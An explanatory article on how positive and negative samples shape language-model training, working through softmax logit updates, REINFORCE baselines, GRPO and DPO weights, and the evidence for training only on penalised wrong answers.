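# Positive and negative samples in language model training: why penalising wrong answers does little when right ones are improbable

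## How training raises and lowers the probability of answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions well. In much of this later stage, the model or a person writes an answer to a prompt, a human rater or an automatic checker judges it, and training makes that answer more or less probable. A positive sample is an answer judged right or preferred to another, and a negative sample is one judged wrong or less preferred.

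On hard problems, a model produces many wrong answers and few right ones, so it matters how much the model can learn from the wrong ones. In *ExPO*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that lowering the probability of wrong answers does little unless the model already gives right ones a high probability, that only raising the probability of right answers can overshoot, and that training should therefore do both. Assessing this argument takes some mathematics, mostly about a single function.

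### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model writes an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses them one at a time. Each choice depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) sets it out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

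The letter π stands for the policy, the usual name for a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and this product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of about 0.13. Training programs mostly work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens.

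At each position the network computes a raw score for every token v in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, z_v. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Suppose the prompt asks for 7 × 8, and the only possible tokens are 54, 56, 58 and 63, with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11. Dividing each by the sum gives a probability of 0.61 for 54, 0.22 for 56, and 0.08 for each of the other two. Adding the same number to all four logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

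The success rate, p, is the total probability the model gives to right answers on a prompt. Here p is 0.22, the probability of 56, the only right answer. On a longer problem, many texts can end in the right result, and p is the sum of their probabilities.

### One step on one answer

To make an answer y more probable, a training program computes the gradient of log π_y, which is the set of rates at which log π_y changes as each model parameter increases. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that raises log π_y. The step size, η, controls how far the parameters move. To make y less probable, the program moves them in the opposite direction.

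The effect on the logits follows from the softmax in two lines. Taking the logarithm gives

log π_y = z_y − log Σ_u exp(z_u)

Raising z_y itself adds to the first term at a rate of 1 and to the subtracted term at a rate of π_y, so log π_y rises at a rate of 1 − π_y. Raising any other logit z_v leaves the first term alone and increases the subtracted one, so log π_y falls at a rate of π_v. One step that rewards y therefore does this:

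- the logit of y changes by +η(1 − π_y);
- every other logit changes by −ηπ_v.

A step that penalises y reverses both signs. In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Li (2025) gives the general form, which multiplies both lines by a signed weight A, called the advantage. Li also points out that the logit changes always sum to zero.

The table applies the rule to the multiplication example with η = 1, a far larger step than real training takes. Probabilities are rounded.

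| Answer | Logit | Probability at the start | After rewarding 56 | After penalising 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| 56 (right) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 58 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 63 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Rewarding 56 raises its logit by 0.78 and lowers the logit of 54, the strongest competitor, by most of that amount. Penalising 54 lowers its logit by only 0.39, because the factor 1 − π_y is small for an answer that is already likely. It also raises the other three logits in proportion to their answers' previous probabilities, whether or not those answers are right. Zhou and colleagues base their argument on this last fact.

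Some papers, such as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), differentiate the probability π_y instead of its logarithm. This multiplies every term in the gradient by π_y, which leaves the directions unchanged but shrinks the step on an improbable sample.

A more serious simplification is that the formula treats logits as if training changed them directly. Training changes the model's parameters, usually billions of them, and the same parameters help produce the logits of every token after every prompt. The formula gives the intended change in the logits, but a training step may cause other changes too. Zhou and colleagues simplify further by treating whole answers as items on a list, each with its own independent logit. This makes the algebra tractable, but real answers share tokens and parameters.

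### Where the answers come from

Training is on-policy when the current model writes the answers it learns from, and off-policy when they come from an older copy of the model, another model or a fixed dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) treats the fixed dataset as a separate, offline case.

On-policy training uses answers sampled from the model itself, so each answer appears about as often as its probability implies. A right answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand attempts, and the wrong answers in a batch are mostly mistakes the model tends to make. A fixed dataset isn't tied to the model's probabilities, so it can contain excellent solutions that the model would almost never write and mistakes that it would almost never make.

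In practice, large systems generate answers on one set of machines and update the model on another, so the answers come from an older copy of the model. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes this mismatch as inevitable. The standard correction multiplies each sample's weight by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. An answer whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore counts double. This keeps the average update correct, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes that the ratio can make training unstable once the two models diverge. Most current methods therefore clip the ratio, which stops it from moving an update beyond set limits.

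### Four methods and their weights

Wang and colleagues show that nearly all the methods in use multiply the gradient of an answer's log-probability by a signed coefficient. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how they set the coefficient.

Supervised fine-tuning gives every answer in a dataset of good answers a coefficient of 1. In a similar method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and the right ones get a coefficient of 1 and the rest get 0. Both are positive-only training, since a wrong answer is either absent from the data or has no effect.

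REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples answers on-policy and uses the reward as the coefficient. Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, often the average reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and no baseline, wrong answers have no direct effect, so REINFORCE is positive-only too. With a baseline of 0.25, a right answer gets a coefficient of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25, so REINFORCE also uses negative samples.

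The average update is the same in both cases. In the logit formula, an answer v gains η(1 − π_v) whenever the model samples it, which happens with probability π_v, and loses ηπ_v(1 − π_v) on average from the times the model samples something else. These cancel, so adding a constant to every reward makes no difference on average. The constant does change the variance of the estimate, and *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the baseline that minimises it, an average of the rewards that gives more weight to answers with large gradients. In on-policy training with many samples, an explicit penalty therefore affects what the model learns less than one might expect. The cancellation fails when there are few samples or when the answers come from a source other than the model.

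Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) takes its baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. The program samples G answers with rewards R₁ to R_G and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Code usually adds a small constant to the denominator, as in the version that *OR Else* (2026) presents, to avoid dividing by zero. Answers that score above the group's average get a positive weight and answers below it a negative one, so GRPO uses both kinds of sample.

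When rewards are right-or-wrong and k of the G answers are right, the proof of the main theorem in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) implies a weight of √((G − k)/k) for each right answer and −√(k/(G − k)) for each wrong one. With two right answers out of eight, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the two right answers together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, or all eight right, every weight is zero and the prompt produces no update. Without the division by the standard deviation, the method is REINFORCE with the group's average reward as its baseline.

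*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the update above from GRPO's loss through the softmax, with A_i as the multiplier, provided that the current model stays close to the copy that generated the samples. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token of an answer, so a correct line of algebra in a solution that ends in the wrong number receives the same penalty as the line with the error.

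GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first, using simple rules that rewarded correct final answers and the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The experiment showed that a pretrained model could be trained further mostly on graded samples of its own work.

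Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a fixed set of pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a dispreferred answer y_l, and from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π_ref. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

L = −log sigmoid( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

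The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as balancing the reward against the distance from the reference model. Each ratio measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. Both ratios equal 1 before the first step, so the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and falls as the preferred answer's log-ratio rises relative to the dispreferred one's. Every DPO pair includes a negative sample, and the gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the dispreferred one's down.

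### Accuracy, spread and distance from the start

A method can raise the success rate and still make a model worse in other respects, so experiments usually track how widely the model spreads its probability. The standard measure is entropy:

H = −Σ_v π_v log π_v

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The four-answer example has an entropy of 1.05, and the maximum for four options is 1.39. For long answers, researchers usually average the entropy over the tokens.

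Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a single prompt with success rate p, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a 5% chance per attempt has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. Zhu and colleagues use Pass@1 to measure how reliably the model solves a problem in one attempt, and Pass@k at large k to measure how many problems it can still solve given many attempts. Training can raise Pass@1 and lower Pass@k at large k if the model becomes nearly certain to solve some problems but loses the ability to solve others.

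Drawing exactly k answers and checking whether any is right gives a noisy estimate of Pass@k. Evaluators instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the right ones, c, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two right answers out of eight, the estimate of Pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79.

The last tool is a penalty that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that the current model writes, and it is zero only when the current and reference models agree. Many methods maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL. In the example, rewarding 56 once raises the KL from zero to about 0.20, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.02, compared with a gain of 0.28 in the success rate. Wang and colleagues' template includes the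 penalty in the coefficient, so training gives a smaller increase in probability to an answer that is already more probable than it was under the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model, which predicts human ratings, is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason matters much less when an automatic checker judges mathematical answers. Zhu and colleagues report that researchers working on reasoning often set the penalty's coefficient very low or drop the penalty altogether, and He and colleagues set the coefficient to zero. In such experiments, the judged samples and the clipping mainly determine which answers gain or lose probability.

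Comparing whole training methods leaves the role of the samples unclear, because methods such as GRPO and supervised fine-tuning differ in both their data and how they weight it. A more precise question is what a model learns from the correct answers, and what it learns from the incorrect ones, when the set of judged answers is fixed.

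## The argument that wrong answers teach little when right ones are rare

Probabilities add up to one, so when training makes a wrong answer less probable, other answers must become more probable. Rewarding a right answer raises that answer's probability directly, whereas penalising a wrong one spreads the lost probability over the other answers according to how probable the model already makes them. If the model favours other wrong answers, most of the lost probability goes to them. The softmax rule is enough to calculate this difference.

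### Where the freed probability goes

Let y be the wrong answer that training penalises, c a right answer and w some other wrong answer. The penalty lowers the logit of y by η(1 − π_y) and raises every other logit by η times that answer's probability. Only differences between logits matter, so the change in log π_c is the change in c's own logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. That average is −η(π_y − Σπ²), where Σπ² is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. For a small step this gives

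change in log π_c = η(π_c + π_y − Σπ²)

The sum Σπ² measures how concentrated the model's probability is. It equals 1/n when n answers are equally likely and approaches 1 when a single answer has nearly all the probability. Penalising a wrong answer y raises the probability of the right answer c if π_c + π_y is larger than Σπ², and lowers it if π_c + π_y is smaller. Since Σπ² cannot exceed the probability of the most likely answer, penalising that answer when it is wrong always raises c's probability at least a little, but penalising a less likely wrong answer can lower it.

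The formula for w is the same with π_w in place of π_c. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in the log-odds of the right answer against w:

change in log(π_c / π_w) = η(π_c − π_w)

The result does not depend on the probability of y. Whichever wrong answer training penalises, the right answer becomes less probable relative to every other wrong answer that was already more probable.

Zhu and colleagues derive the same redistribution but count it as a strength, because the probability moves to alternatives that pretraining had already made plausible. They agree with Zhou and colleagues on the algebra but differ on whether the right answer is among those alternatives.

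Probability flows toward likely answers under this kind of update, but other updates are possible. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, objected that the usual penalties push probability down without specifying where it should go. They proposed a target in which the unwanted output has zero probability and all other outputs are scaled up by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same. When they combined a plain penalty on unwanted tokens, which has no such target, with ordinary training on acceptable tokens, the model repeated words 17 times as often as before on one dataset and 38 times as often on another.

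### A common right answer and a rare one

The table shows how much a single small step changes log π_c on two prompts, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. The model gives the right answer half the time on the first prompt and once in a hundred attempts on the second, where two wrong answers share most of the probability. Σπ² is 0.365 on the first prompt and 0.464 on the second. For a reward on the right answer, the same algebra gives a change of η(1 − 2π_c + Σπ²).

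| Step | First prompt: probability of the answer | Change in log π_c | Second prompt: probability of the answer | Change in log π_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward the right answer | 0.50 | +0.365η | 0.01 | +1.444η |
| Penalise the likeliest wrong answer | 0.30 | +0.435η | 0.55 | +0.096η |
| Penalise the next | 0.15 | +0.285η | 0.40 | −0.054η |
| Penalise the least likely | 0.05 | +0.185η | 0.04 | −0.414η |
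| Average penalty, weighted by how often each wrong answer appears | | +0.365η | | +0.015η |

On the first prompt, every penalty raises the right answer's probability, and the average wrong sample raises it exactly as much as a right sample does. On the second, a right sample raises it about 99 times as much as the average wrong sample, and two of the three possible penalties lower it.

Penalising the 0.55 answer helps the right answer very little. The penalty frees about 0.20η of probability, of which 97% goes to the 0.40 answer and about 0.5% to the right one. Under Zhang and colleagues' proportional rule, the right answer's share would be 2.2%, which is still small. The pattern is easier to see with a large step. With η = 1, the 0.55 answer falls to 0.35, the 0.40 answer rises to 0.60 and becomes the most likely, and the right answer rises from 0.0100 to 0.0101. Penalising the answer that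 is now most likely then moves most of the freed probability back to the previous one. Rewarding the right answer once, with the same η, raises its probability from 0.01 to 0.04.

### Why the ratio is p/(1 − p)

That the two averages on the first prompt agree is no accident of the numbers chosen. Write g(v) for the gradient of log π_v. Averaged over answers sampled from the current model, it is zero:

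Σ_v π_v g(v) = Σ_v (gradient of π_v) = gradient of 1 = 0

Now split the average into right and wrong answers. Let g₊ be the mean gradient over right samples and g₋ the mean over wrong ones. Right samples make up a share p of the total, so p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋ = 0. A penalty moves the model along −g, and therefore

−g₋ = [p/(1 − p)] · g₊

If each sample carries the same weight, penalising a wrong answer moves the model, on average, in the same direction as rewarding a right one, and p/(1 − p) times as far, where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. This factor is 1 at p = 0.5, 1/99 at p = 0.01 and 1/999 at p = 0.001.

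The derivation holds for the gradient of any network, even when answers share tokens and parameters, and not only for a table of answers with independent logits. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result, that g₊ is the gradient of log p, where p is the success rate. On average, a right sample therefore moves the parameters along the gradient of log p, and a wrong sample moves them in the same direction by a smaller amount.

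None of this means that wrong answers contain less information in principle. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, start from the fact that a model's distribution is a mixture of its right answers and its wrong ones:

π = p·π₊ + (1 − p)·π₋

Here π₊ is the distribution of the model's right answers and π₋ that of its wrong ones. Together, π, p and π₋ determine π₊, and Chen and colleagues prove that their training loss, applied to wrong answers alone, recovers π₊ given unlimited data and model capacity. But solving for π₊ requires dividing by p, which multiplies any error in the estimate of π₋ by (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.01 that factor is again 99, so learning the right answers from wrong ones alone requires a very precise estimate of π₋.

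### Equal updates on average, different training in practice

At p = 0.01, a right sample may be worth 99 wrong ones, but wrong samples are also 99 times as common, so the two effects cancel. With on-policy samples, positive-only training (weight 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones) has an expected update of p·g₊ per sample. Negative-only training (weights 0 and −1) has an expected update of −(1 − p)·g₋, which is the same vector, the gradient of the success rate.

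Each one-sided method is REINFORCE with a different baseline. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, positive-only training is REINFORCE with no baseline, an equivalence that *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, also derives. Subtracting a baseline of 1 gives right answers 0 and wrong ones −1, which is negative-only training. Both methods have the same expected on-policy update because a constant baseline doesn't change it.

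Because of this equality, the argument holds only per sample. Each wrong answer teaches little when right ones are rare, but the wrong answers in a large enough on-policy batch would together teach the same thing as the few right ones. So when positive-only and negative-only training produce different models in experiments, the cause must be something the expected update leaves out.

Noise from finite batches is the most important candidate. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the REINFORCE gradient estimate is right on average over batches, but any one batch can differ from the true gradient. On the prompt with the rare right answer, a typical single penalty moves the logits about 0.73η, but the average of these moves has a length of only 0.012η. Nearly all of each step is movement among the wrong answers that later steps have to undo.

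One can express this as the number of samples a batch needs before the expected update is as large as its random error. The next table gives this number for the two prompts above and for a third, which reverses the second prompt's labels so that three answers are right, with probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.04, and one is wrong, with a probability of 0.01.

| Training | p = 0.50 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.99 |
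|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only (baseline 0) | 1 | 99 | about 3,600 |
| Negative-only (baseline 1) | 4 | about 3,600 | 99 |
| Baseline equal to the success rate | 1 | 97 | 97 |

When the probability p of a right answer is near 0, negative-only steps are almost all noise. Positive-only steps are almost all noise near p = 1 if there are several right answers, as there are for any long solution, because each reward then mostly shifts probability from one right answer to another. A group of eight samples is far too small for negative-only training near p = 0 or positive-only training near p = 1. At p = 0.01, 92% of such groups contain no right answer. Positive-only training does nothing with those groups, while negative-only training takes a step in a nearly random direction.

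Unequal weights also break the tie, and a seemingly minor choice in the code can introduce them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares two divisors for the summed gradients of right samples, the number of all samples and the number of right ones. With eight samples at p = 0.01, dividing by the number of right ones makes the expected update about 7.7 times as large, and with very many samples the ratio approaches 100. Training on right answers alone and averaging over those kept therefore gives rare successes more weight. Averaging over the kept wrong answers changes almost nothing at this success rate, because almost every answer is wrong.

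Optimisers also rescale updates. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Small gradients can therefore produce steps of normal size, whether they are consistent or random.

Training samples do not always come from the current model. Zhu and colleagues drew eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts and then updated the model in mini-batches of 256, so after the first mini-batch the answers came from a slightly older copy. The effects are mild when the gap is small. With a fixed dataset, right and wrong answers affect training very differently because, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out, training can always improve the objective by lowering the log-probability of a wrong answer, which has no lower bound. On-policy sampling prevents this because an answer that has become improbable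 stops turning up.

Correcting for the gap restores the equality only if the correction is complete. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the full probability ratio keeps the average gradient at zero, but that clipping or truncating the ratio generally doesn't. When the average isn't zero, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. Positive-only and negative-only rewards differ by such a constant, so under clipping they are different objectives, though the difference is slight when the two copies of the model are close.

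Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and deliberately perturbed the weights of the copy that generated the answers. With a fixed set of answers, training was stable only with positive-only rewards (1 and 0). When they refreshed the generating copy after every step, positive-only rewards were instead the least stable, and rewards centred on the group average were the most stable. They explain the second result by arguing that rewarding samples from a slightly distorted copy pulls the model toward the distortion, which the copy then inherits, so the error compounds. Centring the rewards reduces this pull but doesn't remove it. Anyone claiming that one side is safer than the other therefore needs to specify where the answers came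 from.

### What the baseline does

In the noise table, a baseline equal to the success rate p needs about 97 samples at both extremes, close to the number the better one-sided method needs at each. This is because the baseline gives a right answer a weight of 1 − p and a wrong one a weight of −p. When right answers are rare, each success gets nearly full weight and each of the many failures gets very little, and near p = 1 this is reversed.

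With these weights, right answers supply a share 1 − p of the expected update and wrong answers the remaining p. GRPO splits the update the same way when rewards are right-or-wrong, because its weights for wrong and right answers are also in the ratio p/(1 − p), where p is the group's success rate. If two answers out of eight are right, those two supply three quarters of the expected update, even though the right and wrong sides always carry equal total weight.

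A baseline does more than reduce noise. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines that produce the same amount of noise and found that training still went differently. Its main example had three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The best option started with a probability of about 0.6% and the worst with about 88%, so the right answer was rare. The noise is smallest at one baseline value and grows equally on either side of it, so Chung and colleagues could match the noise by using baselines half a point above and half a point below that value.

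With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the 0.7 option for good. With the higher one, all the runs reached the best option, though it could take longer. A low baseline gives most samples a positive weight, so training makes whatever the model has just tried more likely, and the model tries it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline gives more samples a negative weight and keeps the probability spread out. They also tested a simpler problem with two options, rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of −1. The share of runs that got stuck on the worthless option rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

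The baseline that penalised more did better, which may seem to count against the view that penalties teach little when the right answer is rare. But the main experiments used the natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each sample's update by its probability and changes only the sampled option's logit. Penalising an option then leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged, as in Zhang and colleagues' proportional rule, so likely wrong options get no special advantage. Chung and colleagues do report qualitatively similar behaviour with ordinary gradients. In either case, the high baseline helped by stopping the model from committing to an option before it had sampled the best one often enough. This is a real benefit of negative weights, but it is different from indicating which answer is right.

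Positive-only training on right-or-wrong rewards is a milder case than training with a baseline of −1, because it never reinforces a wrong answer. It can still make the model converge early on whichever right answers appear first.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) supports this account with a proof, also for the natural policy gradient. With positive rewards and no baseline, training can settle permanently on an inferior option. Subtracting the average reward, with a suitably controlled step size, makes training converge to the best option with probability one. The proof relies on the baseline making the updates less aggressive. Noise reduction can't be the explanation, because the noise remains unbounded with or without the baseline.

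As a baseline, the average reward doesn't generally minimise noise either. Han and Hu note that it does so only if reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the gradient. In language models, longer answers have larger gradients, and length tends to correlate with reward. Even in the first example above, with p = 0.50, the baseline that minimises noise is about 0.29.

### What the argument assumes

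The p/(1 − p) result requires on-policy samples, correct judgements, equal weights, steps small enough for the gradient to describe them, and answers that are simply right or wrong. The routine step of dividing by the group's standard deviation is harmless for right-or-wrong rewards, but *GradAlign* (2026) gives a three-answer counterexample with graded rewards in which this division changes the direction of the expected update.

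The claims about *individual* penalties also rely on the table of independent answers, in which a penalty's effect depends only on the wrong answer's probability. In a real network, two wrong solutions may share a mistaken step, so penalising one also lowers the probability of the other.

Shared mistakes can't change the ratio between the average reward and the average penalty, but they can greatly change the noise. Suppose the right answer has a probability p of 0.01 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.99. Each penalty is still only 1/99 as large as a reward, but the probability taken from the wrong answer can only go to the right one, so every penalty pushes in exactly the right direction. One wrong sample therefore gives a nearly noiseless estimate of the negative-only update, whereas positive-only training still needs 99 samples before its signal matches its noise. Training with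 the average reward as a baseline needs 97. Chung and colleagues show that the baseline that minimises noise in a two-answer problem is 1 − p, which here is 0.99, or almost purely negative training.

Real failures probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If hundreds of differently worded solutions all misread the same condition, their penalties add up at that step and largely cancel elsewhere. This leaves a weak but consistent signal, which an optimiser such as Adam can amplify. If the solutions fail for unrelated reasons, the table with many wrong answers describes the situation better. The argument is therefore weaker the more a model's wrong answers share the same mistake.

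Some evidence suggests that failures have usable structure. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) trained one part of a model on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another part on randomly chosen incorrect ones. On new questions, the part trained on incorrect answers became very good at identifying plausible mistakes, while the part trained on correct answers did not make those mistakes much less likely. Wrong answers to some questions therefore carried information about wrong answers to others, which would be impossible if the model kept a separate table for each prompt. However, the experiment used the wrong answers as examples to imitate, so it is weaker evidence of what a model would learn from being penalised for them.

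*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites the finding that near-misses are much more useful for training than random wrong answers, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The finding fits with shared structure, but it would also hold in the table, where penalising a likely wrong answer always raises the right answer's probability more than penalising an unlikely one.

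Wrong answers can also contain some of the same steps as right ones. In GRPO experiments on mathematics, *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of right answers rose least on questions where the wrong answers were partly correct, because the penalty also fell on the correct steps.

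## The case for penalising wrong answers only, and how far it holds

The best evidence for negative-only training comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared it with positive-only training and with two standard methods that use both kinds of sample. Models trained only by penalising wrong answers were nearly as accurate on a single attempt as models trained by the standard methods. They also kept more of their ability to find a right answer when given many attempts.

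### What the experiment found

Zhu and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. They trained it on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and an automatic checker marked each answer +1 or −1. The negative-only run discarded the right answers and the positive-only run discarded the wrong ones, so both trained on fewer samples than the standard methods, GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is an older method that trains a second network to estimate the baseline.

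| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@8 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training that only penalised wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, compared with 13.4 for PPO. Rewarding only right answers raised it by 10.9 points but lowered Pass@256 by 5.7, and the resulting model scored below the untrained one when given four or more attempts.

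The AIME figures are less reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and at Pass@256 the negative-only model solved two more than the base model and three more than the positive-only model. Some of these successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Positive-only training had the best Pass@1 on AIME and also on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 62.6 against 60.9 for negative-only training. The advantage of negative-only training therefore appears mostly when the model gets many attempts.

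The set-up may have slightly favoured the one-sided runs. Zhu and colleagues used a small KL penalty for PPO and GRPO but left it out of the one-sided runs because those worked better without it.

The result was more striking for a second model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer in a "thinking" mode, with long reasoning first, or in a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it in the non-thinking mode. Negative-only training brought it to 94.0% on MATH and GRPO to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the original model scores when thinking. Positive-only training didn't improve it, and made Pass@k on MATH and AMC23 considerably worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that rewarding right answers strengthens whatever the model already does most, even when it is capable of something better. The penalties could move probability toward a better way of working because Qwen3-4B had already learned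 one.

Entropy followed the same pattern. Negative-only training kept it close to the base model's level, positive-only training reduced it quickly, and PPO and GRPO came in between.

### Three explanations, and the loss behind them

In Zhu and colleagues' formulation, positive-only training minimises the average of −p over prompts, and negative-only training minimises the average of 1 − p, where p is the total probability the model gives to correct answers. These objectives have the same gradient, so the difference between the trained models must come from how training estimates that gradient from samples.

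The paper gives three reasons for the success of negative-only training. One is that penalties have little effect on tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. A wrong solution consists mostly of ordinary words and correct notation, which often have probabilities near one, so the factor 1 − π_y makes their updates very small. Negative-only training can therefore penalise a whole solution without damaging the model's grammar or routine algebra.

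Another reason is that penalising a wrong answer moves probability toward plausible alternatives and very little toward nonsense. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, a common way of keeping outputs varied. The bonus lowers the logit of any token that is much more probable than average, right or wrong, and raises improbable tokens even if they make no sense.

The remaining reason is that negative-only training makes no update on a problem when all eight of the model's answers are right. Positive-only training continues to reward whichever right answers turn up, which can make the model drop other valid solutions. This difference helps explain the advantage over positive-only training, but not over GRPO, which also gives every answer zero weight when the whole group is right.

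The loss in this analysis differs from the one Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments. The analysis differentiates a token's probability π instead of log π, so its loss pushes improbable tokens down less. The table shows how much each version lowers a penalised token's logit with a step size of 1.

| Probability of the penalised token | Push when the loss uses log π | Push when the loss uses π |
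|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Using π also changes the average effect of a penalty. Over the model's own samples, the gradients of log π average to zero, but the gradients of π do not:

Σ_v π_v × (gradient of π_v) = ½ × gradient of Σ_v π_v²

The sum on the right measures how concentrated the probability is. Under the π version, a uniform penalty would therefore spread the probability out and a uniform reward would concentrate it, which seems to explain the entropy results.

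This explanation doesn't apply to the actual runs. The training loss in the paper's appendix uses the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the token's probability under the copy of the model that wrote the answer. The gradient of this ratio is π/π_old times the gradient of log π, so the two gradients are the same when π equals π_old. Improbable wrong tokens are then pushed down at nearly full strength. Clipping stops the penalty once a token's probability has fallen 20% below its value in the older copy, but the penalty can resume with the next batch of answers. A better explanation of the entropy results is the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found when most samples have a positive weight.

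### How much depends on the starting success rate

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a favourable choice for negative-only training. At its initial accuracy of 63.2%, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 1.7, so the average wrong sample moves the model 1.7 times as far in the useful direction as the average right one. At 75.7% accuracy, the ratio is 3.1. Some MATH problems are much harder for the model than its average accuracy suggests, but right answers were fairly common on most problems.

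The improvement on AIME, where the model started at 6.1%, doesn't contradict this, because Zhu and colleagues trained the model on MATH and what it learned there carried over. The share of MATH problems with at least one right answer in 256 attempts was 96.9% both before and after training, so the penalties didn't make more of them solvable. Negative-only training mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. Zhu and colleagues agree that it refines existing knowledge and doesn't add new behaviour. They also list as a limitation their reliance on Qwen models, which reason well before any such training.

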